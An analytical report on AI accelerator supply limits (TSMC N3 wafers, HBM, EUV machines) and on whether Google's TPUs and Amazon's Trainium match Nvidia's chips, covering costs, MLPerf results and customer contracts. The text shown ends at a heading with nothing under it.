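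Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' share of leading-edge logic are far lower, at 7% to 11% for 2024 and 10% to 12% for 2025, depending on the analysis. The figures are not directly comparable, because SemiAnalysis counts only N3 wafers and includes CPUs and networking chips, whereas Epoch AI counts only accelerators and compares them with the output of both the 3- and 5-nanometre families.

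Epoch AI's wafer counts can account for much of the gap. The world produced about 1.4 million N3 wafers and 2.4 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. A tenth of the total is about 380,000 wafers, or 27% of N3 output if all were N3. Twice as many wafers would be 54%, before counting any CPUs or switches. N3 output is also growing, so this isn't a forecast for 2026, but it shows how a buyer with a tenth of the leading-edge market can use more than half of one process's output within a year or two.

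Logic wafers were the softer limit in 2024 and 2025, and AI companies could have outbid phone makers for them at little cost. Logic dies make up only about 13% of an accelerator's component cost, so paying double for wafers would raise that cost by about 13%. According to Patel, TSMC also prefers AI chips to phone chips because they earn it higher margins. But TSMC doesn't auction wafers. Patel says that customers get them by ordering early and signing contracts they can't cancel, and that when Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could find only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

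TSMC could still shift some N3 wafers from phone chips to AI accelerators. Chiam and colleagues put phones' N3 use in 2026 at 437,000 wafers, and estimate that a quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin, that quarter would supply about 2 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts he expected the United States to add in 2026.

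Even a quarter may be hard to get. Patel expected global smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026, a much steeper drop than his colleagues' written forecast of the same month. But he thought sales of cheap and mid-range phones would fall most, and N3 is used mainly in expensive ones, such as iPhones. Apple can free more N3 wafers by moving new models to N2, TSMC's next process. If AI does take 86% of N3 by 2027, other customers will have few wafers left to give up.

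TSMC is getting more out of its existing N3 plants by running them above their rated capacity and moving some production steps elsewhere. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reported that N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share was 28% in the last quarter of 2025. Total revenue rose by almost 40% over those three quarters, so N3 revenue must have grown by about 60%. Higher prices may explain part of that, but the limit on N3 output has clearly been rising.

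The larger additions come later. TSMC's second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional N3 plant in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, according to 张. N2 family capacity should more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of TSMC's October call. That will help accelerators indirectly at first, by moving phone chips off N3.

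### A ceiling from lithography

Logic and memory factories both depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Patel uses this dependence to estimate how many gigawatts of AI chips the world could make in a year. By his count, one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

A wafer goes through an EUV machine once for each of its finest layers. An N3 wafer has about 20 such layers, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total at about 2 million once the other wafers are included. This leaves 0.9 million passes for 176,000 wafers, or around five each, which is plausible because memory has far fewer EUV layers than logic. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes

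75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year.

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and that ASML will deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. If ASML delivers 87 in 2028 and 93 in 2029, the total at the end of 2030 will be 680 to 730, consistent with his figure of 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could support 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

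No one expects every machine to be used for AI, as Patel himself says. Starting from 275 machines, the table shows the ceiling if AI gets all of them and if it gets half. The last column illustrates demand by taking the 20 gigawatts Patel gives for the United States in 2026 and doubling it every year.

| Year | EUV machines at year-end | Ceiling if AI gets all (GW a year) | Ceiling if AI gets half (GW a year) | Demand doubling yearly (GW) |
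|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 99 | 49 | 20 |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 40 |
| 2028 | 512 | 146 | 73 | 80 |
| 2029 | 605 | 173 | 86 | 160 |
| 2030 | 705 | 201 | 101 | 320 |

AI demand passes the ceiling set by EUV machines in 2028 if AI gets half of them, and in 2030 if it gets all of them. Patel's own estimate is that EUV becomes the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Until then, chipmakers are held back by a lack of clean rooms rather than a lack of machines to put in them.

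Machine speed matters as much as AI's share. Patel leaves out throughput improvements for simplicity, but he says ASML's newer machines are much faster than its early ones and that the company is working to raise light-source power from 500 to 1,000 watts. At 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the ceiling for 2030 would be about 270 gigawatts. Memory makers also plan to stack cells vertically within each die around the end of the decade, which would greatly increase the bits they get from one EUV pass.

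Other errors make the ceiling too high. ASML takes each finished machine apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Machines that ship in 2030 will therefore process few wafers that year, and excluding them lowers the ceiling to about 173 gigawatts. Future logic processes may also need more EUV layers than N3, which would lower it further.

The least certain part of the forecast is how ASML and its suppliers will respond. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs roughly $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay far more for the machines. Patel thinks money can't speed up production much, because the machines need near-perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss and parts from thousands of other specialised suppliers. His argument is convincing for the next two years but less so for 2030, because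 suppliers that decided in 2026 to expand would have four years to train people and build workshops. The 200 gigawatts is therefore best read as an estimate of what current plans would allow.

### What the suppliers said in late 2026

SK hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to its third-quarter results (SK hynix, 2026). On the results call, it described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). In June, it was quoting waits only as far as 2028 (Financial Express, *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*).

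Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, so calling it "sold out" means counting orders still under discussion. SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Customers may exaggerate their needs in a shortage, as TSMC's customers seem to do, although SK Hynix's contracts discourage this by requiring deposits. The company's 80% operating margin in the third quarter, across all its products, is stronger evidence of a shortage, because a memory maker can earn that much only when buyers can't get the memory elsewhere.

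The best evidence that memory is the tightest input is that some customers plan to replace stacks of twelve memory dies with stacks of eight. SK Hynix explained that these customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Twenty-four dies make two of the taller stacks or three of the shorter ones, so the same memory could go into 50% more accelerators. This helps only if customers can also get logic dies and packaging for the extra chips, so those making the change must expect memory to run out first. 董 mentions rumours that one of them is Nvidia.

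The shorter stacks may reduce memory per chip by less than their height suggests, because they would use HBM4E dies, which each hold more data. SK Hynix has included a possible switch to eight-high HBM4E in its supply plans, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

SK Hynix is expanding carefully. Its newest plant in Cheongju should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and its first plant in Yongin is due to start production in 2027. The company will build the shells of later factories early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. It also warned that new factories won't raise bit output proportionally, because HBM needs more processing per bit and finer circuits now bring smaller gains.

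TSMC's Wei similarly said in October that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). He also said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, which should free some wafers for AI. TSMC still kept its 2026 capital spending plan unchanged.

### Which input was scarcest, and when?

The table gives the most likely limit on world accelerator output in each period. The entries from 2027 onwards are forecasts.

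| Period | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Packaging | TSMC could meet about 80% of CoWoS demand in September 2023. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS in late 2024 but only 64% of HBM. |
| Mid-2025 to end of 2025 | HBM | The four used 92% to 97% of HBM in the second half, and 84% to 86% of CoWoS. |
| First half of 2026 | N3 wafers or HBM | Chiam and colleagues put N3 first and memory next. Epoch AI expected memory to stay the bottleneck through 2027. |
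| Late 2026 | Probably HBM | Customers are choosing shorter stacks to build more chips. |
| 2027 | HBM and N3 wafers | Most new memory and N3 plants open in late 2027 or 2028. |
| 2028 onwards | Possibly EUV machines | Patel's calculation, if ASML's suppliers don't expand faster. |

The entry for early 2026 is the hardest to settle. Chiam and colleagues considered N3 one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest, but expected that designers would quickly run short of HBM if they got more logic. If the two limits were that close, relaxing either one alone would have added few chips.

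The answer can also differ between companies. Designers reserve wafers and memory in advance, so each company's output depends on the scarcest input in its own allocation. Nvidia ordered N3 wafers early and may run out of memory first, while Google asked late and may run out of wafers first. Wei's complaint in July that packaging was limiting his customers' growth is consistent with this. Some of them probably had memory and logic waiting for space on his packaging lines, even if HBM was scarcer worldwide.

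## What would count as matching Nvidia's accelerators?

A rival accelerator matches Nvidia's when it gives a buyer as much useful training or inference per dollar, at the scale and by the date the buyer needs. A chip can therefore match Nvidia's for one buyer but not another, or for inference but not training. Claims of parity often rest on peak arithmetic speed alone, which is only one factor in whether a chip meets this standard.

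### From peak speed to useful work

A chip reaches its peak rate only when every arithmetic unit always has data to work on. The quoted peak can also mislead, because some makers assume that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which doubles the figure.

DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, shows why memory often limits inference. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one), according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters fill 671 gigabytes, so storing them takes at least five H200s or three B300s.

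To generate one token for one user, the chips must read 37 gigabytes and do about 74 billion operations. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second and does 2,500 trillion operations per second would need 4.6 milliseconds for the reading and 0.03 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Serving many users at once spreads some of the reading across them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. A chip with lower peak arithmetic speed but better memory can therefore be better for inference.

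Training handles many thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic counts for more. The useful work a cluster does each second is

useful training compute = chips × peak rate × model FLOP utilisation × share of time running.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak throughput that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips lose the rest while they wait for memory or for each other, or run inefficient code.

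The last factor depends heavily on cluster size. Suppose each chip causes one interruption every five years, and the whole cluster loses 20 minutes to repeated work and restarting each time. A cluster of 10,000 chips then stops every 4.4 hours and loses 8% of its time. A cluster of 100,000 chips stops every 26 minutes and loses three-quarters of its time. The largest workable cluster size therefore depends partly on how quickly software recovers from faults. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes tools that route data around failed links, find slow machines and resume from a recent saved copy of the model.

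### When a cheaper, slower chip wins

Buyers can compare accelerators by dividing the total cost of each by the useful compute it delivers. The total includes the chip, its share of the network and building, and electricity. Buyers spread the purchase price over the years they expect to use the chip, so a $50,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over five years and $12,500 over four.

In this invented example, chip A has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and costs $20,000 a year in total. Chip B has a 20% lower peak and costs 40% less.

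| Chip | Cost per year | MFU | Time running | Cost per 10²² useful FLOP | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | 40% | 90% | $7,050 | – |
| B, same utilisation | $12,000 | 40% | 90% | $5,280 | 25% cheaper |
| B, break-even | $12,000 | 30% | 90% | $7,050 | equal |
| B, poor software | $12,000 | 25% | 90% | $8,460 | 20% dearer |
| B, slightly worse at both | $12,000 | 35% | 75% | $7,250 | 3% dearer |

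The break-even point is A's utilisation multiplied by the cost ratio and divided by the peak ratio, or 40% × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 30%. In the last row, neither the lower utilisation nor the extra downtime alone would make B more expensive.

The margin is much smaller if only the chip is 40% cheaper. If the chip accounts for $12,000 of A's $20,000 total cost and the other costs stay the same, B costs $15,200 in total and must reach an MFU of 38% to break even. Slightly worse software can therefore cancel out the discount on the chip.

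Comparing cost per unit also works only if the buyer can make up for a slower chip by buying more. At equal utilisation, 100,000 of chip A do as much work as 125,000 of chip B. If B's maker can deliver only 80,000, a training run that would have taken 90 days takes about 141. Data centre capacity is a similar limit. If both chips draw the same power, a site filled with B does 20% less work than one filled with A.

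Announced orders are a poor guide to how many accelerators will be running by a given date. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.1 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs in July, and fewer than 5% of them were in operation. However, the index misses many private clusters.

### What the software has to do

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, dates from 2007 and runs only on Nvidia's chips. Programmers use it to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the accelerator. CUDA also includes compilers, libraries of ready-made kernels and debugging tools. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, Amazon's is Neuron and Huawei's is CANN, while Google's TPUs rely on a compiler called XLA.

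A compiler translates a model into instructions for the chip and decides which data to keep close to the arithmetic units. For the operations that take the most time, engineers often write kernels by hand. In attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, a simple kernel processing 8,192 tokens writes a table of 67 million scores to memory and then reads it back, many times in every layer. A better kernel gets the same result by working through the table in small blocks without ever storing the whole of it, so the chip spends far less time moving data.

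Kernels also have to be numerically accurate. A common 8-bit format can represent only whole numbers between 8 and 16. A chip that added 0.4 to 8 ten times, rounding to this format after each step, would still have 8 instead of 12. Good kernels therefore keep running totals in a more precise format. Such a mistake may not stop a training run, and the developer may notice only days later that the model has learned less than it should have.

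Clusters also need communication libraries, which combine results from thousands of chips while the chips keep computing. When a run slows down, engineers need profilers, tools that record what each chip was doing, to find the cause. Much of this software is invisible to researchers, who write models in a framework such as PyTorch and expect them to run. If the framework supports a rival chip badly, someone has to rewrite part of the model before running it.

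ROCm resembles CUDA closely enough for tools to translate much CUDA code automatically. The translated program should give the same answers, but a kernel tuned to the memory sizes of one chip may be slow on another. Triton, a language that OpenAI released for writing kernels, can produce code for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but a kernel tuned for one may also be slow on the other.

### Why large laboratories depend less on CUDA

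Frontier laboratories already employ kernel engineers to get more performance from Nvidia's chips than the standard libraries deliver. They train only a few kinds of model, so they need to tune relatively few kernels for a new chip. They can also spread the cost of that work over a very large order.

In the example above, each chip B saves $4,000 a year at equal utilisation. Suppose that reaching this utilisation takes 100 engineers at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. The savings exceed this cost above 12,500 chips. A laboratory with 100,000 chips would save $400 million a year, eight times the cost of the engineers. A firm with 1,000 chips would save only $4 million, so it has to use standard code. If that code reaches an MFU of less than 30%, the firm is better off with Nvidia.

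Air Street Press projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91% of accelerator mentions in open research papers in 2026, and AMD's for 1%. But among contracts with a disclosed size, 16 of OpenAI's 26 gigawatts and five of Anthropic's six are for other companies' chips. These contracts are weaker evidence of parity than they seem, because most of the capacity had not been built by July and a laboratory that can't get enough Nvidia chips may accept worse ones.

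The barrier may also be falling for smaller firms. AI coding agents can now monitor training runs and adapt kernels, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on the latest public tests. Nvidia can use them too, so they won't necessarily narrow its lead.

### What MLPerf measures

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, the best-known set of public tests. In MLPerf Training, a company trains a given model to a set quality and reports how long it took. In the main division, everyone uses the same reference model. The quality target prevents companies from gaining speed by using arithmetic too imprecise to train the model well. Training times vary by chance, so companies repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the others. For most models, the average is still uncertain by roughly 5%, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

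The November 2026 round of MLPerf Training had seven tests, and only Nvidia's chips had results in all of them. They also accounted for 80% of entries in the main division, according to NVIDIA (2026). Google entered its TPU v7, and AMD entered its MI350 series but skipped the two largest models. Amazon and Huawei were not on the lists of submitters for the November 2025 and June 2026 rounds (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025; MLCommons).

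A chip's absence from a benchmark is weak evidence about its performance. Google did not take part in November 2025 either, and a year later its TPUs took only 11% longer than the same number of Nvidia GB300s to train DeepSeek-V3. Two operators of the same chip can also differ by about that much. On that test, with 256 Rubin GPUs each, the cloud company CoreWeave took almost 10% longer than Nvidia.

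Software improvements can be larger still. Hardwareluxx reports that, on unchanged hardware, AMD gained about 20% and Nvidia 20% to 85%, depending on the model. In June, 8,192 GB300s took 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, according to NVIDIA (2026), and in November they took 1.53. Nvidia's newer hardware also raises the standard. Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 in the November round, so a rival that matches last year's Nvidia chip may still be well behind the current one.

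MLPerf Training ranks systems by time, and the fastest entry rarely uses the least chip time. Nvidia's record for DeepSeek-V3 is 1.38 minutes on 10,240 GB300s, or about 14,100 chip-minutes. A tenth as many of the same chips took 8.03 minutes, or about 8,200 chip-minutes. The record ranks higher even though it used 72% more chip time.

For the same reason, claims about scaling efficiency depend on the largest number of chips the maker includes. Google gives 96% for scaling up to 4,096 TPUs. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* shows that training was 2.96 times as fast on 8,192 chips as on 2,048, an efficiency of 74%. Nvidia's figures above imply 58% for a tenfold increase in chips. Real training runs are much larger than these tests, so each chip does more work between exchanges of data and the losses should be smaller.

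Runs this short also provide almost no evidence about reliability. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about a 0.5% chance of an interruption in 1.38 minutes. The clusters are small by frontier standards too. Hardwareluxx reports that 550,000 Nvidia GPUs now work together in SpaceX's Colossus 2, more than 50 times as many chips as in the largest MLPerf entry.

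### Inference tests

MLPerf Inference measures how many requests a system can handle, and some tests limit the response time. The April 2026 round included accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reported that Google did not enter the TPU v7, and that AMD skipped the most advanced model, DeepSeek-R1, but said it would submit results later. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) described the companies' results as only partly comparable because they chose different systems, models and scenarios. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that in September, Nvidia entered Rubin for the first time and AMD ran up to 512 chips.

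A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, uses agentic work such as coding, checks that the agents complete their tasks and records power use. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives provisional results for one large model, in which Rubin's output per kilowatt was 11 times the GB300's. Much of that difference probably comes from how the two systems were set up, because the GB300s handled 48 requests at once and the Rubins 1,024. In training, Rubin was at most twice as fast per GPU. Even between two Nvidia chips, then, the size of the lead depends on the workload and the required response speed.

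SemiAnalysis runs an open alternative called InferenceX. Its AgentX test uses artificial text but replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses, the growing conversation and the helper agents that a main agent starts. Testers vary the number of simultaneous sessions and measure how quickly each user gets an answer and how much the system produces in total. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists results per chip, per megawatt and per dollar, and links each one to a public log and the script that produced it.

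*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that the benchmark mainly uses standard versions of open-source serving software. The benchmark's results are therefore closer to what an ordinary customer gets, while MLPerf shows what a chipmaker's own engineers can achieve. A laboratory with good kernel engineers should get results closer to MLPerf's.

InferenceX doesn't test training, and its cost figures depend on SemiAnalysis's assumptions about prices. Nvidia maintains the program that generates the test load, although the code is open for rivals to check. When InferenceX launched in October 2025, SemiAnalysis promised to add Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium within two months. By November 2026, its list included the TPU v7 and OpenAI's first chip, but not Trainium or any Huawei chip.

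### A checklist for parity

To match Nvidia's accelerators for a particular buyer and kind of work, a supplier has to meet every condition below. The power condition applies only where electricity limits the size of the site.

| Condition | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The buyer's model fits and responds fast enough with many users | A high peak rate |
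| Correctness | The trained model is as good as one from Nvidia's chips | A run that finishes without an error |
| Software | The buyer's own team, or standard code, reaches break-even utilisation | A result that the chip maker's engineers tuned |
| Cost | Total cost per unit of useful work is no higher than with Nvidia's current chip | A lower chip price, or a comparison with an older Nvidia chip |
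| Scale and reliability | A cluster of the size needed trains for weeks, with lost time counted | A benchmark run of a few minutes |
| Power | Each megawatt does at least as much useful work | Low power use per chip |
| Supply | Enough chips are installed and working by the date needed | A contract measured in gigawatts |

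## Have Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium met those conditions?

Google's TPUs meet most of the conditions for companies that write much of their own low-level software, and both Google and Anthropic train frontier models on them. Anthropic is also a very large user of Amazon's Trainium, but outsiders know much less about how well it trains models. Supply is the weakest point, because Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself, and most of what outside customers have ordered will arrive in 2027 or later.

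### How the designs differ from a GPU

A GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, each with its own matrix units and scheduling circuits. When one group of calculations has to wait for data, the scheduler switches to another. This makes GPUs flexible, but the scheduling circuits take up space and power without doing any of the model's arithmetic.

TPUs and Trainium do most of their computation in a few much larger matrix units called systolic arrays. In recent TPUs, each array is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and each cell holds one of the model's parameters. Inputs enter along one edge and move one cell each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the result to a running total from one neighbour and sends the new total to the next. The grid does 65,536 multiplications per cycle but needs only 256 new inputs, because it uses each input 256 times. Trainium's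 arrays work the same way and measure 128 by 128 cells.

A large grid wastes capacity when a matrix's width isn't a multiple of the grid's width. The TPU's grid is 256 numbers wide, so a matrix 300 wide needs two passes, which have room for 512, and 41% of that capacity goes unused. A unit that works in blocks of 64 would need five blocks and waste only 6%. Frontier models use matrices thousands of numbers wide, and developers can choose multiples of 256, so this matters mainly for models designed for other chips.

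The compiler does much of the scheduling in advance, including when each block of data moves from HBM into the chip's small, fast internal memory. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, an introduction on the Neuron Science website, describes this as designing the silicon, compiler and interconnect together. Scheduling in advance works less well when the amount of work depends on the data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 "experts" (separate groups of parameters), and the number of tokens each expert will get can't be determined before the model runs. Engineers either reserve a fixed space for every expert, which leaves some of it empty, or write kernels by hand.

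Google and Amazon also connect more chips into each tightly linked group than Nvidia does. A TPU v7 pod has up to 9,216 chips, in blocks of 64, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Amazon's Trainium3 servers each have 144 chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72.

### Specifications

The table gives the makers' figures for each chip, with computing speed in petaFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations a second). The Trainium4 row comes from HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, which assumes that Amazon's announced improvements apply to each chip. The bandwidth shown for Rubin is inferred from the same article's comparison.

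| Chip | Available | Peak rate (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | late 2024 | 1.3 at 8 bits | 96 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2.0 at 8 bits | 141 | 4.8 |
| Trainium3 | late 2025 | 2.5 at 8 bits | 144 | 4.9 |
| TPU v7 | late 2025 | 4.6 at 8 bits | 192 | 7.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 5 at 8 bits, 15 at 4 bits | 288 | 8 |
| TPU 8t (training) | 2026 | 12.6 at 4 bits | 216 | 6.5 |
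| TPU 8i (inference) | 2026 | 10.1 at 4 bits | 288 | 8.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35 to 50 at 4 bits | 288 | about 19 |
| Trainium4 | second half of 2027 (planned) | 25 at 4 bits | 288 | 24.5 |

TPU v7 comes close to the GB300 at 8 bits, with a 9% difference in peak speed. That difference accounts for most of the 11% by which Google's chips trailed the same number of GB300s on MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test, so Google's software seems to lose little performance compared with Nvidia's. But the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and TPU v7 offers no such gain.

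Google's next generation falls further behind Nvidia's per chip, and on paper Google needs almost three TPU 8t chips to match one Rubin in training. Oracle and Google claimed in October 2026 that TPU 8t delivers nearly three times the compute of the previous generation per pod. Google's published peaks are 121 exaFLOP/s for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips and 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a full TPU v7 pod, a ratio of 2.8. But the TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the v7 figure is for 8-bit, so a developer who trains at 8 bits should expect a much smaller improvement.

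A Trainium3 chip has half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300, so Amazon uses more chips. Its largest Trainium3 server, which 3DTested describes as almost beating Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, has 144 chips to Nvidia's 72. The two systems have nearly the same peak 8-bit speed (363 and 360 petaFLOP/s) and the same 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and Amazon's has 22% more memory bandwidth. But Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, so Nvidia's system is three times as fast at 4 bits.

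Amazon now aims for Trainium4 to have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed, up from six, and five times its bandwidth, up from four, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. HeadTopics estimates that the new target is 50% to 71% of the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin. By the time Trainium4 ships, it will probably be competing with Rubin Ultra.

Amazon also announced Trainium3SR, an inference chip that doesn't use HBM. It stores the model's parameters in SRAM, a faster memory built into the logic die. Trainium3 processes the user's input, and Trainium3SR then generates the answer. Amazon claims this pairing raises its Ergo model's output from about 400 to 2,200 tokens a second. Because HBM is scarce, a chip that doesn't need it could add inference capacity without taking memory from other accelerators.

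However, SRAM takes up a lot of space on the logic die. A whole Trainium3SR system has 512 gigabytes of it, and Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so the model doesn't fit in one system without further compression.

### What frontier training runs have shown

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives unusually detailed reliability figures. The run used several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p, an older generation, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. Without special software, training would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines after each failure. Google's system dropped the failed group of chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of full speed, so training paused for only tens of seconds.

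If each stop lasted 30 seconds, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would lose 2% of its time instead of three-quarters. Google's TPUs spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so roughly 89% of the total time went to new steps. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, which it trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, but Google and Meta may define lost time differently.

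Google also looked for chips that keep running but give wrong results. It repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected such errors, and about 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault. Google reported these numbers itself, but the finished models are strong evidence that TPUs meet the conditions for correctness, scale and reliability when Google runs them.

The best evidence from outside Google comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it divides the work among them, so we know that all three can contribute to training a frontier model, but not that each could train one alone.

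Anthropic has described some faults that come with using several kinds of chip. In August and September 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. Two involved TPUs. One was a wrong setting on some TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was in Google's XLA compiler, in an approximate method for quickly finding the most likely next tokens. The method sometimes dropped the most likely token because parts of the program ran at different numerical precision.

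The compiler bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on the number of requests and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. These bugs affected inference rather than training, but a customer without compiler specialists might have taken much longer to find them.

### From internal chip to product

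Google first used TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and later rented them out through its cloud. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due to come online in 2026. In April 2026 it ordered several gigawatts more from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Converge Digest puts this second order at about 3.5 gigawatts.

The size of these commitments became public with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October for its planned share offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists three items for TPUs:

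- about $161.2 billion in rent for TPU systems leased through Broadcom, on five-year terms;
- at least $114.5 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033;
- an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and others, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

These add up to $401 billion to $426 billion, or about half of the compute deals that the filing names. The true TPU total may be lower, because Anthropic didn't disclose how much of the $114.5 billion is for TPUs, as the commentator Michael Parekh notes in *Google's TPU Moment* (2026). The minimum owed to Google has risen from $111.1 billion in a confidential draft, which Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described in September, to $121.3 billion in the amended November filing, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports.

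Most of this capacity was not running in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute of all kinds in those six months, while the Broadcom leases alone will average about $32 billion a year. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of the Broadcom capacity came online later in the year. Anthropic must pay Google a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as Google delivers it. The contract therefore protects Google if demand falls, but does not ensure that Anthropic gets its chips on time.

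Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, its parent company's finance chief told analysts, without naming the customers (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Meta, which had reportedly agreed in February to rent TPUs from Google, was using them in October to serve models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Serving models is an easier test than training them, because a failed chip affects only the requests it was handling.

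Two more customers appeared in late October. Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027 and increase its TPU capacity over several years. It announced a multi-gigawatt expansion of its Nvidia capacity on the same day, Nellis reported in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026), but The Information relied on one unnamed person and OpenAI declined to comment. Parekh points to firmer evidence of interest: a job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on optimising OpenAI's frontier models for TPUs, in both training and inference.

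Outside customers can't count on getting as many TPUs as they want. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July that the company's first priority was to allocate itself enough chips to compete at the frontier. Anthropic warned investors of the same risk with its cloud suppliers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Nvidia's customers also face shortages, but Nvidia doesn't need to reserve most of its chips for a competing chatbot.

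### Project Rainier and other Trainium customers

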